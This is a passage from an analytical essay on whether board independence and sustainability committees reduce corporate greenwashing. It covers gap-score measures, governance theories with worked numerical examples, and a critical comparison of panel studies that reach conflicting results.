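# Board independence and sustainability committees as checks on greenwashing

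## The gap between environmental claims and performance, and the directors meant to police it

Greenwashing means presenting a company's environmental conduct as better than it is. It can be a label on a bottle, a "net zero" pledge with no plan behind it, or a long report of accurate figures chosen because they flatter the company. Companies have plenty of room for it because outside checks are often missing and usually light. According to the OECD's *Global Corporate Sustainability Report 2025* (2025), almost 12,900 of the world's 44,152 listed companies publish sustainability information, and they make up 91% of world stock-market value. Only 42% of them have an outside firm check the information. Some 3,061 companies obtained "limited" assurance, in which the assurer runs fewer tests and looks for signs of a material misstatement. Another 918, about 7% of those that disclosed, obtained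 "reasonable" assurance for at least part of what they published, which is the level normally required in audits of financial accounts.

Much of the checking therefore falls to the company itself, where the directors have authority over the managers. Research on boards and greenwashing has concentrated on directors who are independent of management and on board committees responsible for sustainability. Either might narrow the gap between what a company claims and what it does, or might only approve a report that looks good.

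### Greenwashing, decoupling and underreporting

Scholars have not settled on one definition of greenwashing. *The agency of greenwashing* (Ghitti, Gianfrate and Palma, 2023) collects many. The Oxford English Dictionary defines it as disinformation that an organisation spreads to look environmentally responsible, while Greenpeace defines it as misleading consumers about a company's environmental practices or a product's environmental benefits. Some researchers define it as selective disclosure, where a company publishes good news and leaves out the bad, and others as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about it.

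The main disagreement about greenwashing is whether it requires intent. In the older view, it is a deliberate act, close to lying. Ghitti and colleagues take a broader view and look for a gap between "talking" and "walking", whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The broader view suits a study of boards because an outsider can read a company's report and look up its fines, but can seldom find out what its managers intended. Here, greenwashing means that gap, which can result from carelessness or optimism as well as fraud.

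Decoupling is a wider term than greenwashing and covers a mismatch in either direction between what an organisation says or formally adopts and what it does. A company that adopts an environmental policy and then ignores it has decoupled policy from practice. So has a company whose sustainability committee never alters a decision, which is one reason to be careful about treating a committee as evidence that a company acts on its claims.

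A company can also underreport, disclosing less environmental progress than it has made. A manufacturer might cut its emissions and keep quiet about it, perhaps because any public claim risks a lawsuit. KPMG's *On the Sustainability Committee Agenda* (2026), a guide for British boards, observes that some organisations are reducing or refining their disclosures while the risk of litigation over claims such as "carbon neutral" remains significant. Underreporting also misleads readers, but it isn't greenwashing, and a remedy for one can easily make the other worse.

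### Scoring the gap

To study thousands of companies at once, researchers need a number. Yu, Luu and Chen (2020), in *Greenwashing in environmental, social and governance disclosures*, identified greenwashers as companies that reveal large quantities of data but perform poorly, and scored 1,925 large companies relative to their peers. Scores of this kind start from two figures for each company, one for how much it discloses and one for how well it performs. The two sit on different scales, so the researcher restates each as a distance from the average of the company's peers, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely a group's scores spread). The gap score is the first distance minus the second:

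*gap score = (disclosure − peer mean) ÷ peer standard deviation − (performance − peer mean) ÷ peer standard deviation*

Suppose a company has a disclosure score of 62 in an industry where the mean is 45 and the standard deviation is 10, so it is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Its performance score is 50, where the mean is 55 and the standard deviation is 12.5, so it is 0.4 standard deviations below the mean. The gap score is 1.7 − (−0.4) = 2.1. A researcher would read this positive score as greenwashing, because the company discloses much more than its peers but performs somewhat worse.

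Now suppose the company publishes less, and its disclosure score drops to 50. That is only +0.5 above the mean, so the gap falls to 0.9. Measured greenwashing has fallen by more than half, although the company's environmental performance hasn't improved. To reach the same gap without disclosing less, the company would have to raise its performance score from 50 to 65, from below the industry average to well above it, which would surely cost more than cutting the report.

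| Case | Disclosure | Performance | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company at the start | 62 (+1.7) | 50 (−0.4) | 2.1 |
| It discloses less | 50 (+0.5) | 50 (−0.4) | 0.9 |
| It performs better | 62 (+1.7) | 65 (+0.8) | 0.9 |
| An underreporter | 40 (−0.5) | 65 (+0.8) | −1.3 |
| A silent polluter | 29 (−1.6) | 35 (−1.6) | 0.0 |

A gap can close because a company does more or because it says less. A finding that companies with a certain kind of board have lower gap scores is, on its own, compatible with both explanations. The gap score also falls by the same 1.2 whether the missing twelve points of disclosure were vague boasts, which readers are better off without, or emissions figures, which they needed.

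The company in the bottom row of the table pollutes heavily and publishes almost nothing, but it scores zero, the same as a company that is average in both respects, because the score measures the mismatch between disclosure and performance, not the damage. The score also depends on how much other companies publish. If the rest of the industry published more and the mean disclosure score rose from 45 to 57, our company's gap would drop from 2.1 to 0.9 without any change in its own behaviour. A company with exactly average performance that reports with unusual candour, including bad news, would score +1.7 and count as a greenwasher by this measure, even though everything it published was true.

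Yu and colleagues studied environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters together, so a high score in their data may not concern the environment. Such studies also often take their performance figure from commercial ratings of companies' ESG conduct, which are based partly on what companies say about themselves.

### What a board does, and who counts as independent

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss that person, approves strategy and large spending, and answers to the shareholders who elect it. Spencer Stuart (2025), an executive search firm that surveys British boards every year, says the board's purpose is to oversee and advise management, guide long-term strategy, plan for the chief executive's succession, oversee risk, and safeguard the company's health and reputation. A director could protect that reputation either by correcting a flattering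 report or by approving one.

Directors oversee environmental claims part-time. The boards of the 150 largest companies in Spencer Stuart's UK survey have an average of 10.3 members and meet 8.2 times a year, and 62% of their non-executive directors sit on at least one other listed company's board. In the American edition of the survey, the average for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, is 7.1 meetings a year (Spencer Stuart, 2025). Managers and their staff draft the sustainability report, and directors see what managers bring them and anything else they think to request.

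*The Corporate Governance of Environmental Sustainability* (Aguilera, Aragón-Correa and colleagues, 2021), a review of 124 articles, distinguishes between a company's environmental strategy, its environmental performance (such as emissions) and its disclosure. The distinction matters here because a board could change one without changing the others.

Listing rules or codes define an independent director as a board member with no executive post and no material tie to the company. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, the board must determine that the director has no material relationship with the company. Some facts disqualify a director regardless of the board's view. These include having worked for the company in the past three years, having received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of that period (excluding director fees), and working for a business whose dealings with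 the company exceed the greater of $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue. Most companies on the exchange must have a majority of independent directors.

The UK Corporate Governance Code instead lists warning signs that a director may not be independent. These include employment with the company in the past five years, a material business relationship with it in the past three, close family ties to its directors or senior employees, and more than nine years on the board. A board may still call such a director independent if it explains why.

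The largest American companies have little room to become more independent by these tests, since Spencer Stuart finds that the chief executive is the only non-independent director on 65% of S&P 500 boards. But the tests concern money, employment and family, so a director can pass all of them and still owe the seat to the chief executive's goodwill, or know nothing about emissions accounting. Tonello, Marchis-Mouren and Jones (2025), in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, found that companies credit 15% of S&P 500 directors with expertise in environmental, social and governance matters, up from 5% in 2021. The share is 10% in the Russell 3000, a much broader index of US companies. Companies supply these descriptions themselves, and Tonello and colleagues warn that the label may mean general familiarity rather than technical skill.

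### Sustainability committees

Boards delegate detailed work to committees of a few directors. The best known is the audit committee, which oversees the financial accounts. A sustainability committee is responsible for environmental or social matters; many studies call it a CSR (corporate social responsibility) committee. The board sets out the committee's duties in a charter, called terms of reference in Britain. Under a typical charter, the committee reviews the company's environmental policies and targets, monitors progress against them, keeps up with regulation and the concerns of outsiders, reviews the sustainability report before publication, and reports to the full board with recommendations. Its duties are mostly to monitor and advise, while management and the full board generally decide whether to close a plant or pay for a cleaner one.

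KPMG recommends more than that in its guide. It says the committee should test whether the company's commitments are credible, including the assumptions behind a plan to cut emissions, the capital the plan needs and how much control management has over the result. The committee should also check that its responsibilities and those of the audit committee neither overlap nor leave a gap. On greenwashing, KPMG says the whole board should make sure that public statements are supported by evidence and match actual performance. KPMG sells assurance of sustainability reports, so it has a commercial interest in recommending controls and checks, and the guide only describes what committees ought to do.

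Sustainability committees are much more common in some countries than in others. In Britain, Spencer Stuart counted 81 among the 150 largest companies in April 2025, or 54%. The count had risen quickly, from 46 in 2022, which was 15 more than the year before (Spencer Stuart, 2022), to 81 in 2024 (Spencer Stuart, 2024), but it did not change in 2025. Spencer Stuart (2024) gives the European Union's new reporting requirements as one explanation for the rise. The number may stay level, since KPMG reports that some organisations now question whether a separate committee is the best arrangement.

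In the United States such committees are uncommon. Spencer Stuart's 2025 figures for the S&P 500 show an environment, health and safety committee on 15% of boards, up from 8% in 2015, and a committee for public policy or social responsibility on 6%, down from 10%. Even if no company has both, only about a fifth of the index has either, not much more than ten years earlier. Committees of the first type are concentrated in the more polluting industries, with 45% of utilities and 43% of energy companies having one, against 1% of financial and information technology companies. Tonello and colleagues report that most boards at other companies leave the subject to the committee that nominates directors and oversees governance. The Society for Corporate Governance (2025), a US professional association, also finds that companies' sustainability reports most often name that committee as the main overseer.

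Worldwide figures look higher, partly because they weight companies by market value, which favours the largest. The OECD (2024) reported that companies with a committee overseeing sustainability made up more than half of world market value. The OECD says its dataset records whether a sustainability committee reports directly to the board, so a committee of managers might count. The share is higher still on a looser measure, board oversight of climate issues, which requires no committee. De La Cruz, Evain-Wilkes and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate Sustainability*, found that companies with 70% of market value said they had such oversight in 2024, up from 53% in 2022.

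Even the British count covers quite different committees. The 81 committees have 35 names, among them "safety, health and environment" at the oil producer Ithaca Energy and "innovation, sustainability and excellence" at the engineering group Smiths. Those with sustainability in the title meet about four times a year. A researcher who records only whether a company has a committee will code one that spends three of those meetings on workplace accidents the same as one that spends all four on carbon targets.

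### Substantive and symbolic governance

If a study finds that companies with more independent directors, or with a sustainability committee, have smaller gap scores, the governance may be substantive, meaning that it changes what the company does. For example, directors ask why emissions have not fallen, management funds new equipment, and the performance score rises towards the claims. The governance could also be symbolic and change only how the company appears. The committee might sign the report to make it look respectable, or have a lawyer remove anything that might attract a complaint, while the factory runs as before.

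If the first reading is right, changes in the board should come with changes outside the report, such as in pollution, environmental fines or spending on abatement. If the second is right, only the disclosure should change. A single company may show some of each, and a committee that strikes out a false claim falls between the two, because it stops the company from misleading readers but doesn't reduce pollution. The board may also have made no difference to performance or disclosure, because companies choose their own directors and committees, and one that already intends to clean up may appoint a committee as part of that plan.

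## Theory: why outside directors might stop greenwashing, and why they might approve it

The usual economic argument for outside directors begins with a conflict of interest between managers, who make a large company's important decisions, and shareholders, who own most of the money at stake. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, argued that such companies survive by dividing the steps of each decision among different people. Managers propose a course of action and carry it out, while others approve the proposal beforehand and measure the results afterwards. Managers may check one another's work, but nobody has sole charge of both roles in the same decision.

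### Directors as monitors

The board is the highest check on managers in Fama and Jensen's scheme, because it can refuse their proposals and dismiss them. The scheme fits a sustainability report well enough, although Fama and Jensen weren't writing about the environment. Managers draft the claims and directors approve them, so a manager who wants to exaggerate needs the approval of people who can refuse it. Managers then publish the report and run the plants, and a year later directors compare the results with the claims.

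The same conflict of interest tempts managers to exaggerate their company's environmental record, since confident claims cost almost nothing to write. As Aguilera and colleagues describe it, cautious managers tend to avoid cleaner equipment and staff training because these cost a great deal now and pay off only in the long term.

Directors also need a reason to use their power, since refusing a chief executive is unpleasant and the company's money isn't theirs either. Fama and Jensen argue that reputation gives them one. Most outside directors are managers or senior decision-makers at other organisations, where their careers depend on their reputation for good judgement. A board seat lets them show that they are good at controlling decisions. Their fees are small compared with the value of that reputation, and a visible failure of control during their time on the board would seriously damage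 their careers.

This argument is weaker for greenwashing because it concerns the interests of shareholders, and an inflated claim may serve them. If the claim wins customers and nobody finds out, a director who cares only about the share price has no obvious reason to object. The monitoring theory therefore works only if greenwashing is bad for shareholders. Ghitti and colleagues find that companies that greenwash more have lower market values, but they also cite earlier research that found no significant market penalty. The causation could also be reversed, because a company in difficulty has more to gain from a flattering story.

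The threat to directors' reputations is also weaker with greenwashing. In Fama and Jensen's account, a takeover damages directors' reputations because outsiders buy the company when its own controls have failed. A misleading environmental report is unlikely to lead to a takeover.

Fama and Jensen thought it natural for managers to nominate outside directors, provided the company's controls were working well, because managers know what expertise the board lacks. But a director who hopes for further seats then has a reason to seem agreeable to managers. The worry is greatest for a "co-opted" director, who joined the board after the current chief executive took office and so may owe the seat to that person.

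### What managers tell the board

Fama and Jensen, whom later writers often cite in support of independent boards, expected inside managers to be the most influential board members, because insiders have detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. They expected a large company to put several top managers on its board, so that the directors could hear each one's view of the others' proposals and performance. Directors would also seek information about the top managers from lower-level staff.

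On most boards of the largest American companies, the chief executive is the only insider, so the outside directors may hear about the company mainly from the person they are supposed to check. Environmental facts are especially easy to lose before they reach the board. For example, the board might read that a site is "on track" even though an engineer knows that a filter fails in cold weather and the plant manager knows that its replacement has been delayed by two years.

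Harris and Raviv (2005) built a mathematical model of this problem in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*. In the model, a board chooses the scale of the company, though they note that any strategic decision would do. The best choice depends on two facts. Managers learn one through their work, and outside directors can learn the other if they make an effort. Profit falls by the square of the distance between the chosen scale and the best one. The outside directors want the highest profit, but managers enjoy running something bigger and would choose a scale that is too large by a fixed amount, their bias. Because each side knows the other wants something different, neither tells the other everything.

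For example, leaving aside the outsiders' fact, if the managers' bias is 2, the company loses 2², or 4, when managers decide. If outsiders decide and managers tell them nothing, the outsiders can only choose the scale that is right on average, and the expected loss is the variance of the managers' fact. With a standard deviation of 3, that is 9, so shareholders do better with the biased managers in charge. If the bias were 4, the company would lose 16 under the managers, and the outsiders should decide even without knowing the managers' fact. In the full model, managers pass on some of what they know, which reduces the loss from outside control, but Harris and Raviv still conclude that shareholders sometimes do better with insiders in control.

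For greenwashing, the scale can represent the boldness of a claim. Managers want a bolder claim than the facts support, and directors don't know the facts. When the managers' bias is large, even uninformed directors can do some good by cutting claims back.

Outside directors may be able to stop greenwashing with a simple veto. Harris and Raviv describe work by Gillette and colleagues in which insiders know which projects are good but want the board to accept all of them, while uninformed outsiders can refuse any project. In theory, if the average project loses money, either the outsiders veto everything or only the good projects go through. When Gillette and colleagues ran the game as an experiment, only the good projects went through in the great majority of cases. A board that refuses any claim lacking evidence might get a similar result without understanding emissions accounting. But it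 would have to start by believing that the average claim is inflated. Harris and Raviv suspect that outsiders who believed the average project was sound would accept every project, which would make outside control worthless. I suspect many directors believe the average claim in their own company's report is sound.

A board can also try to get better information by being less threatening. Harris and Raviv summarise an earlier model by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira in which the board may want to promise not to judge managers' performance on what they reveal. An emissions manager will keep quiet about a missed target if she expects to lose a bonus over it, but will speak up early if she expects help. But a board friendly enough to be told about the problem may also be too friendly to remove the claim that hides it. *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?* (Adams and Ferreira, 2009) presents a later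 model in which a chief executive's shareholding and private benefits have opposite effects on his or her willingness to share information with the board. The same board might therefore learn much more from one chief executive than from another.

### Structures that exist to reassure outsiders

Institutional theory, which comes from sociology, explains why a company might set up a committee that controls very little. Outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have certain structures, and one without a safety department looks negligent even if it has few accidents. But following every formal rule can get in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps the structure, which earns it trust, and lets the work carry on separately.

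Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, trace the idea of decoupling to 1970s research on schools, where formal standards seemed to meet government demands while teaching changed little. The same can happen in a company without anyone being cynical. Members of a sustainability committee can read their papers carefully, ask sensible questions at quarterly meetings and sincerely believe that plants are carrying out the committee's decisions when they are not.

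Decoupling is hard to observe, so Westphal and Zajac studied share buyback plans. In these plans, a board approves the purchase of a stated number of the company's own shares, and researchers can later check how many the company bought. They followed large American companies over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Companies were more likely to leave their plans unfulfilled when top executives had power over the board, and when influential people at the company had reason to know, from experience or from contacts elsewhere, that a company could get away with it.

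Independent directors can still matter despite these results. Westphal and Zajac argue that a board with real influence will make sure managers carry out the plan, even though it takes cash out of the managers' hands. Researchers studying greenwashing therefore need to know who has power over whom, as well as how many directors count as independent.

An empty policy can also do harm. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied incentive plans meant to tie executives' pay to profits over several years. Many companies announced such a plan and then awarded little or nothing under it. Using ten years of data from over 400 companies, Westphal and Zajac found that share prices could rise on the announcement even when the company did not carry out the plan. They argue that a familiar sign of good governance moves the price because investors can't see inside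 the company and have to guess how other investors will react. Companies that adopted plans symbolically were also less likely to make other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board.

A new sustainability committee could similarly relieve pressure for something stronger, such as an outside check of the emissions figures. In a more recent talk, *The Systemic Symbolic Management of Corporate Purpose and Social Responsibility*, Westphal argues that symbolic board control over social responsibility directly extends the earlier practice with pay and buybacks. This newer form may be harder to detect, because a buyback plan contains a number, while a committee's charter mostly commits the committee to reviewing things, which it can do without changing anything.

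Directors may have personal reasons to approve greenwashing. Ghitti and colleagues suggest that independent directors gain a green reputation when their company looks green, and that this helps them win seats on other boards. Concern for reputation, which makes directors strict in Fama and Jensen's theory, would then make them lenient. Outsiders see the company's image but seldom learn that a director removed a false claim from a draft. A director has good reason to be careful if a regulator or journalist seems likely to expose the claim, but otherwise has more to gain from the image. Ghitti and colleagues offer this incentive to explain their finding that greater board independence is associated with more greenwashing, though they did not observe directors' motives.

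In resource dependence theory, which Aguilera and colleagues also review, directors supply things the company needs, including knowledge, contacts and legitimacy. A former environmental regulator on the board might show managers how to cut emissions or might only make the report look more credible, and the company's list of directors would be the same either way.

### What a committee adds

The best argument for a committee is that a task shared by everyone tends not to get done. In Harris and Raviv's model, outside directors have to work to become informed, and whatever one learns is available to the rest. As their number grows, each feels less responsible and makes less effort.

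Three directors who know that checking the company's emissions figures is their job can do better than nine who don't feel responsible for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three has a 40% chance of finding out whether the figures are accurate, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If each of the nine makes so little effort that their individual chance is only 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%.

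A committee can also collect information from sources the chief executive doesn't control. Fama and Jensen, quoting an accounting textbook, describe how the audit committee puts the board in contact with external auditors, internal auditors, finance executives and operating managers. A sustainability committee could do the same for environmental claims if it met site engineers and the outside firm that checks the emissions data. If it heard only from the head of sustainability, the board would gain no new source of information.

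Once three directors are responsible for the environment, the rest of the board may stop paying attention to it, even though the full board still approves the budget. The committee may learn that a target is out of reach while the board, in a different meeting, turns down the spending that would have met it. However, lack of authority might make committee members more diligent. Harris and Raviv find that outsiders sometimes have more reason to learn when insiders control the board, because insiders won't hand a decision to outsiders who know nothing. Similarly, a committee that can only make recommendations has to know its subject to persuade the board.

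### An illustration with numbers

The monitoring and information arguments can be combined in a small example, with invented figures. A manager is considering an inflated claim. It brings the manager a gain of *B* if it gets through and a loss of *L* if the directors catch it. Call the chance of being caught *p*. The manager's expected gain is:

*(1 − p) × B − p × L*

This is positive, so the manager makes the claim, whenever *p* is below *B ÷ (B + L)*. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 3, the threshold is 0.25.

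To catch the claim, directors have to learn the relevant facts and act on them. Let *a* be the share of relevant facts that reaches the board, and *s* the chance that directors act on what they learn. The chance that they catch the claim is then *p* = *a* × *s*.

| Board | *a* | *s* | *p* | Manager's expected gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly informed and lenient | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.52 | Claim made |
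| Poorly informed and strict | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.04 | Claim made |
| Well informed and strict | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | −0.92 | Claim deterred |
| Strict, and managers tell it less | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 | Claim made |
| Well-informed committee, inattentive board | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.04 | Claim made |

Replacing lenient directors with strict ones doubles *s* from 0.4 to 0.8, but *p* reaches only 0.24 and the manager still makes the claim. Doubling the information as well raises *p* to 0.48, and the manager no longer makes it. If managers respond to the stricter board by telling it less, so that *a* drops to 0.2, *p* is 0.16, which is still above the lenient board's 0.12. Managers would have to withhold half of what they used to reveal to cancel the improvement. But at *a* = 0.2, even directors who always acted would catch the claim only a fifth of the time, too rarely to deter it. In the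 last row, a committee has doubled the information available, but the other directors rarely act on it, and the board does no better than the strict board that had little information.

The penalty matters as much as the board. If directors merely send the draft back for correction, the manager suffers only slight embarrassment and some delay. Lowering *L* from 3 to 1 raises the threshold to 0.5, so the manager would make the claim even to the well-informed, strict board. The example also assumes the manager knows that the claim is inflated. Nothing will deter a manager who sincerely believes the claim, and *p* is then just the chance that the directors correct an honest mistake.

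### What each theory predicts

The manager in the example can respond to a strict board by saying nothing, so monitoring the report alone should change disclosure but not performance. To improve performance, directors also have to use their power over budgets, pay and appointments. Good monitoring can raise the gap score, because reporting bad news candidly counts as extra disclosure.

Companies also choose their own boards, which can mislead researchers. In Harris and Raviv's model, a company adds an outside director only after something has changed that makes another outsider worth having, and the same change can affect profits directly. For example, a new pollution law might lead a company both to recruit an environmental expert and to replace its boilers. The last row of the table allows for this selection problem.

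| Theory | Disclosure | Performance | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Fewer inflated claims, perhaps more bad news | Rises only if directors also press for action | Usually narrows, but candour can widen it |
| Strict board, managers withhold facts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Friendly board | Inflated claims may survive | May rise, as managers report problems sooner | Narrows if performance rises |
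| Legitimacy and decoupling | Rises | Little change | Widens |
| Directors seeking a green reputation | Rises and becomes more flattering | Little change | Widens |
| Specialist committee with the board's attention | Becomes more accurate | Rises if the board funds its proposals | Usually narrows |
| Committee that takes the subject off the board's agenda | Rises | Little change | Widens |
| Selection, with no effect of the board | Follows the company's existing plans | Follows the company's existing plans | Could go either way |

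## Panel studies of independent directors and the disclosure gap

Most tests of these theories use panel data, which cover many companies over several years. For each company and year, researchers record the share of directors who count as independent and some measure of the gap between claims and performance. They use a regression to estimate how the gap varies with the share of independent directors among companies of similar size, profitability and debt. This estimate, the coefficient, is negative if more independent boards go with less greenwashing and positive if they go with more.

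Yu and colleagues found less greenwashing at companies with more independent directors, but Ghitti and colleagues found more, although the two studies covered almost the same years and probably many of the same companies.

### Opposite results from almost the same years

Yu and colleagues followed 1,925 large companies in 47 countries and territories from 2012 to 2016. They drew the companies from a world share index, leaving out financial firms and those with headquarters in tax havens. They measured disclosure with a Bloomberg score that rises with the number of items a company publishes, good or bad, out of more than 900. They measured performance with Asset4, a set of environmental, social and governance ratings from Thomson Reuters. From these two measures they calculated a gap score, which they adjusted for the average in each company's industry.

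In their main models, the coefficient on the share of independent directors lies between −0.79 and −0.87. At −0.85, a company whose board is 60% independent would have a gap score 0.085 lower than a similar company at 50%. That difference is small, about a ninth of the sample's standard deviation of 0.79. But the independent share varied much more widely across the sample, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. An increase of that size goes with a gap score 0.23 lower, or 0.29 standard deviations, which is a lot for a single feature of a board.

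Yu and colleagues describe the result as a 1% increase in independent directors leading to 0.85% less greenwashing. This description is mistaken, because a percentage change means little for a score that averages 0.04 and is often negative. They also found less greenwashing where institutional investors owned more of the company, but board size made no clear difference.

Ghitti and colleagues studied the 500 largest US companies by revenue between 2012 and 2017. They built six measures comparing Refinitiv ratings, which they regard as giving credit for commitments, with evidence of what companies went on to do. One used the green score that *Newsweek* magazine gave the same companies, based on a published method that outside experts reviewed. Others used Violation Tracker, a database of penalties from US regulators compiled by the non-profit Good Jobs First.

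| Measure of greenwashing | Coefficient on share of independent directors | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Refinitiv rating minus *Newsweek* score | 0.218 | 0.057 |
| Refinitiv rating before a deduction for scandals, minus the rating after it | 0.081 | 0.033 |
| High Refinitiv rating and at least one environmental violation | 0.224 | 0.059 |
| High Refinitiv rating and more violations than the industry median | 0.200 | 0.055 |
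| High Refinitiv rating and larger fines than the industry median | 0.194 | 0.057 |
| Disagreement among Refinitiv, *Newsweek* and S&P | 0.018 | 0.025 |

A rating counts as high if it is above the median for the company's industry that year. The standard error measures how precise an estimate is, and a coefficient less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. By that test, the first five coefficients are clearly positive and the last is not.

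A ten-percentage-point increase in board independence is associated with a difference between the Refinitiv and *Newsweek* scores that is 2.2 points larger on a 100-point scale, and with a 2.2-percentage-point increase in the chance that a company has both a high rating and a violation. About 10% of observations have both, so the chance rises by more than a fifth. The same increase in independence is associated with 0.09 standard deviations more greenwashing on the *Newsweek* comparison, but 0.11 standard deviations less in the data of Yu and colleagues.

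### The same ratings on opposite sides

The two studies may disagree because of how they use the ratings. Both use scores from the same family, since Asset4's ratings later became Refinitiv's. Yu and colleagues treat a high rating as good performance and subtract it, which makes the gap smaller, while Ghitti and colleagues treat it as a sign of what the company has promised, which makes the gap larger. Anything that raises only the rating will therefore appear to reduce greenwashing in Yu and colleagues' study and increase it in Ghitti and colleagues' study.

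Independent directors may well raise a company's rating without changing its pollution or disclosure. The ratings cover governance as well as environmental and social matters, and one of the headings under governance is "board functions". Suppose two companies pollute equally and publish the same amount, but one has more independent directors and so receives a rating of 62 instead of 60. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 (an invented figure, like the ratings), its performance score is 0.1 standard deviations higher and its gap score is 0.1 lower by the first method. By the second method, its rating exceeds its *Newsweek* score by two points more than the other company's does. The published results for a ten-percentage-point increase in independence are 0.085 lower by the first method and 2.2 points higher by the second. A two-point difference in the rating alone could therefore produce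 effects of about this size.

Ghitti and colleagues' sixth measure, the disagreement measure, gives this explanation a little support. It doesn't use any rating to represent the company's promises, and it is the only measure with no clear link to board independence. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large, relative to the measure's spread, as the one on the *Newsweek* comparison.

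Measures that use violations seem more reliable because regulators' records don't depend on a rating firm, but a company counts as a greenwasher only if it has both a violation and a high rating. Suppose regulators penalise 20% of companies each year, regardless of their boards, and half of all companies have high ratings. Then 10% count as greenwashers. If companies with ten extra points of independence have high ratings 61% of the time, 12.2% of them count. This matches the increase in the published results, even though regulators in this example penalised the more independent companies no more often. Separate results for ratings and violations would show which of them accounts for the association.

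Governance ratings could also distort the comparison between countries. In the data of Yu and colleagues, Japanese companies averaged 11 out of 100 for governance and South Korean companies 13, while the whole sample averaged 51. The two countries supply 373 of the 1,925 companies. If governance made up a third of the performance score, a typical Japanese company would lose about 13 points relative to the sample average. Japanese boards in those years usually had few independent directors, so some of the worldwide association may reflect Japan's low governance ratings.

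Yu and colleagues controlled for national differences in corruption, political rights and income, and this hardly changed the coefficient. But Japan is rich and has relatively little corruption, so those controls would not capture what was unusual about its boards. Yu and colleagues could have left governance out of the score or compared companies only with others in the same country, as Ghitti and colleagues did by studying only the United States. The best test would be to calculate both kinds of gap for the same companies. Neither study did that, so the ratings explanation remains a conjecture, though I think it is the most likely one.

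### More talk than action in 58 countries

Taglialatela, Miroshnychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Talk or walk?*, also found that independent boards go with a wider gap, but they used specific questions about environmental conduct and reporting rather than general governance ratings. Such ratings therefore cannot explain every such result. The study followed 3,483 listed companies, most of them manufacturers, in 58 countries from 2002 to 2020. It drew on 25 yes-or-no questions from the Asset4 database. Seventeen covered environmental practice, such as whether a company reports efforts to cut nitrogen oxides or uses environmental criteria to choose suppliers. The other eight covered communication, such as whether it publishes a sustainability report or has signed the United Nations Global Compact, a set of voluntary principles. To measure the gap, the researchers standardised the two totals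 and subtracted practice from communication.

Companies with more independent boards communicated more relative to what they did, as did companies with larger boards and those with more women directors. Companies whose chief executive also chaired the board tended to do more than they communicated. This fits poorly with the monitoring theory, in which a chief executive who runs the board is harder to check.

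Taglialatela and colleagues used stricter statistical methods than the two earlier studies. They related each year's gap to the previous year's board, so that a change in the gap could not have caused the board they measured. They also compared each company with itself over time, which removes the influence of anything permanent, such as a founder's values. They report that the results hold under these checks. However, the one-year delay doesn't rule out the possibility that a company changed its board and its communication at the same time as parts of one plan.

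The measure of practice is weaker. A company gets credit on several questions if it can "describe, claim to have, or mention" a suitable process. The index therefore compares general statements about commitment with more specific statements about operations. A company that exaggerated its recycling programme would score well on practice and look less like a greenwasher.

A CSR committee counts as communication in this index. If independent directors are more likely to set one up, the measured gap widens as soon as the committee exists. The models also adjust for companies with especially high or low practice scores, which partly holds practice constant, so the result may come mostly from extra communication and only a little from neglected practice.

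Taglialatela and colleagues avoid calling the gap greenwashing. They argue that independent directors bring outside views and encourage the company to join public debate. The company may be seeking what they call moral legitimacy, the approval of people who judge whether its conduct is right. A company that acts more than it talks may instead be seeking pragmatic legitimacy, the approval of people who benefit directly, such as customers who want cleaner supplies.

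*Why boardroom composition is key to getting environmental strategy right* (2023), Ivan Miroshnychenko's summary for the Swiss business school IMD, is blunter, explaining moral legitimacy as an attempt "to appear green" and opening with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The index does not check whether anything a company said was false, so it cannot support such a strong comparison.

### When most companies underreport

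In Europe, companies seem to understate their environmental action more often than they overstate it. *Evaluating the Influence of Board Characteristics on Environmental Decoupling* (Pisano, Lepore and colleagues, 2025) found this tendency in 3,061 yearly observations of 728 companies in 20 European countries between 2017 and 2023. Companies with more independent boards mostly had a smaller gap between what they disclosed and what they did, and also better environmental performance.

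Those results are hard to reconcile. If a company already discloses too little, better performance widens the mismatch unless disclosure also rises. For example, a company with disclosure 0.5 standard deviations below average and performance 0.8 above has a gap score of −1.3. If its directors help raise performance to 1.0 and disclosure stays the same, the score drops to −1.5. Researchers would count this as progress if they look for lower scores, but as a setback if they look at the size of the mismatch.

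Pisano and colleagues found that CSR committees, but not independent directors, had a strong positive effect on the amount of disclosure. So if independence does shrink the gap between disclosure and performance, the improvement probably comes from the minority of companies that overclaim, or from modest increases in disclosure at the rest. The lower decoupling at companies with a committee is easier to explain, because those companies both performed better and disclosed more, so their reports could come closer to matching their conduct. For an investor trying to learn what a company does, that is more useful than better performance that goes unreported.

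Decoupling also fell in 2023. Pisano and colleagues suggest that the stricter reporting rules in the European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive could be bringing disclosure and performance closer together, but one year's fall is weak evidence for that.

Yu and colleagues standardise both scores, which puts the average gap close to zero whatever companies do. Their method can therefore show which companies disclose more than their peers relative to performance, but not whether companies as a whole exaggerate or underreport. This makes it risky to apply a negative coefficient from their study to a country where most companies disclose too little, because a board there could lower the score by helping the company improve its performance or by encouraging it to publish even less.

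### Countries, periods and controls

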